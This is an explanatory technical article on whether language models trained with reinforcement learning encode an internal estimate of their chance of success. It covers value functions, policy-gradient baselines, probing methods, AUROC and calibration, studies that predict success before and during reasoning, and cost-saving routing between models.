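# Internal estimates of success probability in language models trained with reinforcement learning

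## What would it mean for a language model to estimate its own chance of success?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models gained part of their skill at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Researchers have asked whether the internal activations of a model trained this way also contain an estimate of how likely its current attempt is to succeed. If they do, developers could use the estimate to abandon poor attempts early or to reduce the computation needed for training. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an estimate, and defining that requires some reinforcement learning theory.

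### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning theory describes a decision-maker that is in a state, takes an action and moves to a new state. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training methods for reasoning models, applies these terms to text in the standard way. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. The policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, which in this case is the language model.

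A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy. Because the model samples its tokens, two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong. The model therefore has a chance of success rather than a fixed outcome, and that chance depends on both the model and the text it is continuing.

In the training discussed here, the model receives a single reward at the end, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This is called an outcome reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program can check the answer. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, typically a network trained on human preferences, which RLVR replaces with a verification function. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model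 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason from such rewards without human-written examples of reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), part of its reward was for accuracy, checked by matching answers or running code, and part was for format. Reward therefore tracks correctness closely but not exactly. A right answer in the wrong format can lose reward, and faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance earns full reward.

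### The value function

The value function gives the expected reward from a partial text s if the model continues as it usually does:

V(s) = E[r | s]

When the reward r can only be 0 or 1, this expectation is a probability. Writing it out,

E[r | s] = 1 × P(r = 1 | s) + 0 × P(r = 0 | s) = P(r = 1 | s).

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) defines value this way in its study of individual neurons. Other conventions only rescale it. Shen and colleagues, for example, score success as +1 and failure as −1, so a success probability p becomes a value of 2p − 1, and zero means even odds.

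Returning to an intermediate state is easier with text than in most reinforcement learning settings. As *VinePPO* (2024) points out, an experimenter only has to feed the partial text back in. With enough computing power, the experimenter can then measure the value of that state by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many succeed.

Suppose an experimenter gives a model a geometry problem and samples 8 continuations from the prompt. Two reach the right answer, so the estimated value is 2/8 = 0.25. She then cuts off one rollout after a paragraph where the model finds a useful substitution, and samples 8 continuations from there. Six succeed, so the estimated value is 6/8 = 0.75. The temporal-difference (TD) error of the step between the two points is the change in estimated value, 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. If the original rollout then goes straight to an answer, the last step has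 a TD error of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 for a correct answer or 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 for a wrong one.

The TD errors along a rollout always add up to the final reward minus the starting value (here 0.5 + 0.25 = 1 − 0.25). With exact values, they also average to zero over the steps the model might take next, because V(s) is already the average over those futures. A positive TD error therefore means the attempt went better than the model's own average, not that the step was logically valid. A valid step that every rollout takes has a TD error near zero.

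Eight samples give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.15 for p = 0.25 and n = 8. A 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 8 runs from about 3% to 65%. Even the jump from 2 to 6 successes is weaker evidence of a real change than it looks. If the true chance were 50% at both points, a gap of four or more successes in either direction would occur about one time in thirteen. With 128 samples per point, sixteen times as many, the standard error falls to 0.04. Many of the experiments score an internal estimate against a target that is itself an average over a handful of samples, so some of the apparent error is sampling error in the target.

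### Why training needs an expected reward

The value function is a working part of the training procedure. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the change to the model's parameters after one rollout is proportional to

(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to that answer. The gradient term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The number in front sets how far to move and whether to move towards y or away from it. The quantity b is the baseline, an expected reward subtracted from the actual one, and the difference r − b is called the advantage.

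Without a baseline, a success gets the same weight in the training update whether the problem was trivial or nearly hopeless, and a failure with reward 0 contributes nothing. Shen and colleagues observe that failure may be expected on a difficult prompt and surprising on an easy one. If the baseline is the value of the prompt, a failure has an advantage of −0.9 on a problem the model solves nine times in ten, but only −0.1 on one it solves one time in ten.

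A toy case shows how a baseline affects noise. Let a model choose between a right answer A and a wrong answer B with equal probability, and let its only parameter be the log-odds of A. The gradient term is then +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With no baseline, sampling A gives an update of 0.5 and sampling B gives 0. With a baseline of 0.5, sampling A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and sampling B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average update is 0.25 in both cases, but the baseline makes the update the same whichever answer is sampled. The noise never cancels this completely in real training. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* that the average is unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero, and multiplying it by the baseline still gives zero. The paper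 describes the value function as the standard, near-optimal choice of baseline. Nobody knows its exact value, so every training method has to approximate it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work on training models from human feedback, approximates it with a critic. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the critic as an additional copy of the language model that predicts a value at every token. PPO combines the critic's predictions into a separate advantage for each token. Writing δ for a TD error and taking rewards without discounting, the usual formula is

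A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 a step gets credit only for the immediate change in value, which is +0.5 for the useful paragraph in the geometry example. At λ = 1 it gets the final reward minus the value before the step, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 if the answer was right. Lower settings reduce noise but let the critic's mistakes into the update, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain.

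Even a network trained only to estimate success can make large mistakes. *VinePPO* found that, in mathematical reasoning, PPO's value network was barely better than chance at ranking candidate next steps. Shen and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the data, because the initial policy produces few answers that are both long and correct, and partly to the newly initialised output layer, which dominates the early gradients.

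*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides these by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, giving +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training penalizes a good paragraph in a failed answer as much as the mistake that made it fail. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

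The group average is computed for a single update and then discarded, leaving no trained value network. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit outcome-based reinforcement learning with bringing out long chains of reasoning. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have largely abandoned critics since then, though interest in critics has recently revived. In more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally leads when each update draws on few rollouts, while GRPO often catches up or overtakes it with larger batches. On a 35-billion-parameter model, Shen and colleagues averaged 80.5 across seven benchmarks with a critic, compared with 76.4 with a modern GRPO variant.

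Neither PPO nor GRPO trains the policy to predict its own success. PPO trains a separate network to do this, which the policy does not need when it generates text, and GRPO trains no such network. The training objective only makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. If the policy nonetheless contains a success estimate, it is a by-product, perhaps of pretraining on human text or of learning to choose good tokens (in an idealised setting, there is a formal link between optimal policies and values). Whether such an estimate exists is therefore an empirical question.

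### Reading hidden states with a probe

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, often with thousands of entries. The hidden state at the latest token draws on all the text before it, so it is a natural place to look for information about how the attempt is going.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict something from a language model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. To look for a success estimate, they run the model on many problems, record a hidden state from each rollout, and label it with the eventual reward. They then fit the probe on some of the problems and test it on the others. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, adds a constant, and converts the result to a probability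 with the logistic function. For example, if a hidden state had only three entries (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the probe had weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) and a constant of −0.2, the result would be 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, for a probability of 0.73.

Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that a probe's test score means little without a baseline. Probes recover a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, whose work Belinkov discusses, demonstrated this by shuffling the labels. Some nonlinear probes scored well even on this meaningless task, but linear ones mostly did not. For a success probe, the obvious baselines are predictors that use simpler features correlated with success, such as the prompt's length or topic.

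### AUROC and calibration

Accuracy is a poor measure of success prediction. If a model solves 80% of its problems, a predictor that always forecasts success is right 80% of the time without distinguishing the problems the model solves from those it fails. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the chance that a predictor scores a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three correct attempts have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three incorrect ones have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The 0.9 is higher than all three incorrect scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The correct attempt therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.78.

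AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves it at 0.78, even though the predictor now gives its highest-ranked attempt only a 9% chance. The predictor is then no longer calibrated. In a calibrated predictor, about 70% of the attempts given a 70% forecast succeed. A predictor can also be calibrated without ranking attempts well. If a model solves 80% of its problems, a predictor that always answers 80% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5 (ties count half). Choosing between two partial answers requires only a good ranking, while a rule that stops an attempt when its chance of success falls below 10% also requires calibration. A good score on either measure can come from the mix of problems, since a predictor that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones will do well on both.

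### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions often conflate three claims: that success can be decoded from the model's hidden states, that the model uses the decoded quantity, and that training on reward produced that quantity.

A probe tests whether the chance of success is decodable from the model's hidden states. To show that it is, the probe must predict success well on problems it has not seen, and better than the comparison predictors do. Even then, the model may not have computed any estimate. Hidden states encode the question, and a probe may learn that this model tends to do badly on certain kinds of questions. In that case the probe produces the estimate, using information that the model encodes for other purposes.

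To show that a model uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the model and see how its behaviour changes. Decoding a property with a probe isn't enough, because later layers may never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a clear case in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for such guessing, but erasing that information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe could identify with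 90% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt word prediction. They suggest that BERT may have used the phrase information in earlier layers, and the phrase result does not rule this out. The parts-of-speech result needed its own control, because erasing the same number of random directions was enough to lower word-prediction accuracy to 56%.

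*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example with truth, a quantity closer to success. The researchers studied a probe for the truth of statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model that they had instructed to answer falsely. They split the hidden states into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only by alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So even when a model uses something related to the probed property, the probe's weights can be a poor guide to which features it uses.

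An intervention gives strong evidence that a model uses an estimate of its own success if raising or lowering the estimate changes the behaviour it should govern, such as whether the model rechecks its work or starts again. A general collapse in performance is weaker evidence, because damage to many kinds of important activations would cause one. Similarly, under Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information in it to perform its task. By that standard, a signal that can be decoded but that the model doesn't use would carry information about success without being the model's estimate of it.

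To test whether reinforcement learning created the estimate, researchers need to fit the same kind of probe to the model before and after that training, on the same problems, and preferably also to a copy that had a similar amount of some other training. Finding the information in the finished model is not enough. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a linguistic property from models even though it was the same in every training example, and so useless for the task. The before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because reinforcement learning changes how often the model succeeds and how it writes, and either change can make success easier to predict even if no new estimate has formed.

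The claims about use and origins are also independent. A model could rely on an estimate it already had after pretraining, and reinforcement learning could sharpen a signal that the model doesn't use.

None of the three would show that the model wants reward. A state that tracks the probability of a correct answer is, so far, only a forecast, and a model could forecast success without wanting it. Xu and colleagues call some of the units they found "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", but they say they chose these names by analogy with neuroscience, so the names are not evidence of wanting either. Such evidence would have to come from the model's choices, above all in cases where the action that earns the reward differs from the one that does the task well.

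## Can success be predicted before the model writes anything?

A success estimate could appear as early as the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the question and before it has produced a token. The value function at that point is the model's success rate on the question. No predictor that sees only the prompt can improve on that rate, because it has no information about which tokens the model will happen to sample. This puts a ceiling on the scores. Suppose a model solves half of the questions in a test 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. A predictor that gives exactly the right rate for every question has an AUROC of only 0.74 on single attempts, because both halves produce successes and failures. (If the model always picks its most probable token, the question alone fixes the outcome and the ceiling disappears.)

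### Training a model to forecast its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early test of this kind at the AI company Anthropic. They added an extra output to a language model, a "value head", which computes a single probability from the last token of the question. They called it P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". The loss on those 30 copies is

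−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 20/30. The head therefore learns the success rate.

On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864 for separating questions it usually got right from the rest. The same head, still trained only on trivia, scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on the school math problems of GSM8K and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of filling in the last word of a passage. Calibration worsened more than ranking did, and on LAMBADA the head gave low probabilities to almost everything. Adding the other three tasks, but not GSM8K, to the training data raised the GSM8K score to 0.752, but the forecasts there went from mostly too low to too high.

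The head responded to more than the question's topic. It gave 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% once the prompt included an encyclopedia article with the answer. On GSM8K, the forecast rose as the prompt revealed more of a worked solution, though misleading hints made it somewhat too high.

However, Kadavath and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters along with the head. Their experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to forecast its own success, but it doesn't show that the model already contained the forecast before this training. The models had only been pretrained on text, so the learning doesn't depend on earlier reward training.

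### A correctness direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the models fixed and used a very simple probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each trivia question, then averaged these states separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. The difference between the averages, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, is a direction in the space of hidden states. The score of a new question with hidden state h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

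score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

The only thing to tune in this probe is the choice of layer. About 2,600 training questions were enough to match the result from the full set of 48,500.

On held-out trivia questions, the direction had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. The models' stated confidence, given as a percentage, did much worse, at 0.50 to 0.64. But a classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's text, computed by a separate OpenAI model, beat the direction for five of the six models.

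The direction moved ahead of the text classifier when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the trivia-trained predictors to other factual questions. For naming the country of a city, the direction scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the classifier 0.66 to 0.71. For birth years of notable people, the direction scored 0.68 to 0.83 and the classifier 0.58 to 0.72. The direction evidently picks up something that carries over between kinds of factual question, possibly familiarity. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A measure of how famous the subject is would predict success on all of these datasets for almost any model.

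Some of the models occasionally answered "I don't know", although the prompt did not offer that option. Those questions lay even further towards the failing end of the direction than the ones the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction also captures confidence. The result is suggestive, but they had counted these answers as wrong in training, so the answers helped to define the failing end. They also did not move the hidden states along the direction to test whether the models would then abstain more or less often.

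The direction trained on trivia failed to transfer to GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.60, although directions trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may rely on different internal mechanisms. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were answering multi-step problems in a single step, which is a different task from reasoning them through. The examples in the GSM8K prompt gave only a final number, with no working, and the models solved just 11 to 44% of the problems.

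### Mathematics and code

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems and let the models write out their solutions. Their main model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. They also used several small Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The problems came from GSM8K, the harder competition set MATH, the American school competitions AMC and AIME, and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

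Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to predict two targets. The first was the model's success rate, which they estimated from 50 samples per mathematics problem for the Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The second was whether the majority answer among five samples was correct. The probes used the hidden state at one of the fixed tokens that chat software inserts after the user's question to open the model's turn. The hidden state at that point draws on the whole question. The researchers chose the layer and the token using validation data.

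They also trained two comparison predictors on the question's text. One used only its length in words. The other, known as TF-IDF, used word counts, with more weight on rare words. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that such comparisons are uncommon in this literature.

The AMC problems come with difficulty scores estimated from students' competition results, so the same hidden states could be used to predict both a problem's difficulty for humans and the model's own success. The numbers below are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

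| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success rate: linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
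| Own success rate: word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success rate: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probe predicts the model's success better than both text predictors in every column. Length is a weak predictor, but counts of individual words alone achieve well over half of the probe's correlation with success.

Word counts do even better on code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on LiveCodeBench, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and word counts had 0.86. For the distilled DeepSeek model, word counts scored higher than the probe, 0.83 to 0.81. Word counts might also explain part of a similar result in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026). On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a linear probe on Qwen3-4B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.881, which fell to 0.842 after Di Cicco removed everything in the hidden states that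 varied linearly with prompt length. Prompt length alone scored 0.657. This control does not remove the effects of topic and vocabulary. Di Cicco also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly be predicting which tasks have short solutions.

### Whose difficulty?

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a "model-specific" notion of difficulty. On AMC, the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than human difficulty scores did at every reasoning setting, and the correlation between its predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned longer. The probe therefore captures more than what students find hard. But a question might be hard for language models in general, so showing that an estimate is specific to one model requires a comparison with another.

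Kadavath and colleagues had made such a comparison with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that differed only in their pretraining data. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two models got right. Model A's average forecast was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's was 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. The forecasts therefore contain some information specific to each model, but the difference is only five to seven percentage points. In a second test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. A predictor trained from model B predicted B's successes better than one trained from A (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.846). For A's successes, the starting model made no difference.

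In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used the hidden states of open models to predict the successes of other models, including closed ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states gave the best predictions for all eleven large target models, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.91. In several cases, another model's hidden states predicted a model's success better than the model's own did.

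This result counts against the idea that prompt probes mainly measure self-knowledge. Qwen3.5-122B has no access to GPT-5's knowledge, so the classifier can only learn which kinds of question GPT-5 tends to fail. A probe on a model's own hidden states may do the same. A high prompt-level AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model has an estimate of its own success, though the result doesn't show that models lack one.

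### Why longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, as GPT-OSS-20B moves from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rises from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probe's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64. This would mean that the forecast gets worse as the model gets better. The two pairs of numbers do not describe the same problems, however. The accuracies are for MATH alone, and the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Separating the datasets changes the picture:

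| Dataset (test questions) | Accuracy, low → high | Linear probe AUROC, low → high | Non-linear probe AUROC, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.831 → 0.823 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.763 → 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.769 → 0.858 |

On MATH, the largest dataset, the AUROC did not fall. Most of the drop in the average comes from AIME, where the model failed only two questions at high effort. The AUROC there depends on how those two failures rank against 28 successes, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change it by 0.5. AMC, which is not in the average, gives better evidence of a decline. On its 2,975 test questions, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 83.7% and the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691.

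One explanation is that a more accurate model gives the probe fewer failures to learn from. The AMC probes had only 640 training questions. At the failure rates in the test set, about 250 of these would be failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. MATH had 6,000 training questions, which would still include nearly 500 failures at high effort, and the probe still performed well there. But the number of failures cannot fully explain how well a probe performs, because the distilled DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort both solved 91.4% of MATH, and the probe's AUROC was 0.74 for the first and 0.84 for the second.

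Fewer failures also lower the highest Spearman correlation any predictor can reach, because more questions tie for the top score. If every question is scored as either right or wrong and a share p is right, even a perfect ranking has a correlation of only √(3p(1 − p)). That is 0.85 at the low-effort accuracy on AMC and 0.64 at the high-effort accuracy. These limits are approximate because the actual target could take six values (0 to 5 correct samples), but the probe's correlations of 0.58 and 0.40 are similar fractions of them, 68% and 63%. Human difficulty is a continuous score with few ties, which helps to explain why it looks so much easier to decode. AUROC has no such limit, so the decline in AMC's AUROC needs another explanation.

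With long reasoning, success may also be decided later, during the reasoning itself. A model that tries several approaches and checks its work may succeed or fail because of something it finds along the way, which can't be predicted from the prompt. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) offers some indirect support. On code, a linear probe could read a problem's difficulty from the prompt about equally well in reasoning models and their baseline counterparts. The models differed much more in how difficulty affected the path of their hidden states during generation. However, that paper measures difficulty rather than success, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not probe the reasoning itself. Sampling each question many more than five times would show whether success rates had become more alike across questions, which would reduce how well any predictor could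 do from the prompt alone.

Lugoloobi and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the signal is still there but no longer linear. At high effort, their non-linear probe, a small neural network, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. That gain comes entirely from the two failures on AIME. On MATH and GSM8K, the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one. For AMC, the paper lists identical scores for both probes to three decimal places at all three settings, which looks like a copying error. When the target was the success rate on AMC, the non-linear probe's correlation at high effort was 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. These results give little reason to think that a more flexible probe would recover what the linear one misses.

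### Choosing a model by predicted success

A forecast made before generation can save money even if it says nothing about self-knowledge. If a cheap model is likely to answer correctly, there is no need to pay for an expensive one. Sending each question to one of several models in this way is called routing. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options and chose the one with the highest

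p̂ − λĉ,

where p̂ is the predicted chance of success, ĉ the option's average cost rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ the weight on cost. With λ = 0.1, a cheap model with p̂ = 0.90 and ĉ = 0.2 scores 0.88 and beats an expensive one with p̂ = 0.95 and ĉ = 1, which scores 0.85.

On MATH, always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort gave 92.0% accuracy for $40.00. The router gave 92.1% for $12.56, the reported saving of about 70%. It sent 40% of the questions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and only 1% to the high-effort setting. The saving disappears against always using medium effort, which gave 91.4% for $11.78. The router cost slightly more than that and was 0.7 points more accurate. Its advantage was clearer at the top of its range, where it reached 93.1% for $26.18, more accurate than any single option and about a third cheaper than always using high effort.

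The router's advantage on the other datasets also depended on the models it was compared with. On AIME 2025, it matched the best model's 93.3% accuracy at about 37% lower cost, but the sample was small (28 of 30 questions correct). On GSM8K, it cost $0.47 to reach 94.5% accuracy, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone reached the same accuracy for $0.43. All of these figures are for majority votes over five answers, with probes trained on similar problems. Probes can be much less accurate on a new dataset. For GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.85 for one trained on MATH.

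Routing helps most when models fail on different questions. In Varshney and colleagues' pool of eleven large models, the best model was right 65.4% of the time and their router added 10.9 points. In a second pool of nine models, all nine were right on more than half of the questions, and the router added only 1.2 points to the best model's 82.2%. The predictor can be simple. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that basic classifiers on one small model's hidden states can compete with more complex routers.

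*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) tests a router that chooses among five options, one of which is both strong and cheap. The router uses the hidden states of a separate 4-billion-parameter model, which generates nothing itself, to predict each option's success and answer length. The strong, cheap option, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the most accurate or within 1.6 points of the most accurate on all nine datasets, at a fraction of the most expensive option's price. Even at its most accurate setting, the router finished 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single option on seven of the nine. On six datasets, users willing to accept five points less accuracy than DeepSeek-V4-Flash could save 15 to 40% of its cost.

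Predicting length mattered because reasoning models can write ten times as much on one question as on another. Predicting length instead of assuming each option's median cut spending by 9 to 33% at equal accuracy on eight of the nine datasets. On most of the mathematics and code datasets, predicted success alone did nearly as well, because models write the most on the problems they fail. Milios and Pal also tested routers for which a developer has to fix the trade-off between accuracy and cost in advance, using separate calibration questions. These routers missed their accuracy targets by 2.2 to 5.3 points.

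## Can success be predicted while the model is still reasoning?

Once a model starts writing, its hidden states can reflect how this particular attempt is going as well as how hard the question is. A probe that reads a partial solution can therefore be more accurate than any forecast from the prompt alone. In the geometry example, nothing in the prompt could show that one attempt would find the useful substitution. But a partial solution may already contain an answer, and judging that answer is a different task from predicting whether an unfinished attempt will succeed.

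### Forecasting an answer and checking one

NYU Shanghai's *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, a news article about a study of the same name, quotes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about 1 + 1. After a short opening paragraph, the model writes that the sum is "definitely 2", then considers binary arithmetic, Boolean algebra and other possibilities before it answers. Only a probe limited to the opening paragraph has to forecast whether the answer will be right, because a probe at any later point can check the 2 the model has already written.

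This can happen even in an experiment that seems to stop before the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model trained with reinforcement learning that runs its layers four times for each token. The model had to decide whether statements followed from a few facts and rules, then give its final answer on the last line. Early versions of the paper cut each solution just before that line and called the test "strictly pre-answer". But in one solution, the model works out that a valve must be closed and writes that the statement "the valve is closed" is true before it begins the final line. Kirin audited 1,557 solutions and found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before the cut.

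A model may have an answer that it would give if asked, even if its reasoning so far doesn't contain one. Researchers test for this by interrupting the reasoning and prompting the model to answer immediately. In an example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a model reasoned for 1,060 tokens about an age problem. When interrupted after 0, 128, 256 and 384 tokens, it answered 99, 99, 112 and 119. From 512 tokens on, it gave the correct answer, 109.

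In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS in this way. They also trained probes to read the model's eventual choice from its hidden states, and asked another language model to infer the choice from the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the interrupted answers and the probes matched the final choice with high accuracy from the beginning, well before it could be inferred from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. An early sign of success on an easy question may therefore be a judgement of an answer the model has not yet written, while on a hard question it is more likely to be a forecast.

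### Checking intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested how well a probe can check a model's intermediate answers. They split the reasoning into paragraphs and started a new section wherever words such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check" suggested a change of approach. They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find any answer in each section and compare it with the correct one. Sections without an answer were merged into the closest section that had one, so each resulting chunk had an intermediate answer and a label of right or wrong.

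The probe takes the last layer's hidden state e at the last token of the chunk and computes

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂).

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the probe's learned weights and constants, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ is the logistic function. The researchers tried inner layers of 16 and 32 units, and also no inner layer, which makes the probe linear. For each model and dataset, they kept the setting with the smallest inner layer among the ten most accurate. In 15 of 24 cases this was a linear probe, so a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries often suffices.

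Of the six models in the study, only Alibaba's QwQ-32B had been trained with reinforcement learning. Alibaba (2025) calls reinforcement learning the core technique behind the model, with rewards from rule-based checks and a general reward model. Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, the model's documentation, also lists supervised fine-tuning. The other five were R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Any effect of reward on these five was indirect, through the text that R1 produced. Zhang and colleagues also found a weaker signal in a non-reasoning model, but the reasoning model they compared it with was one of the R1-Distill models.

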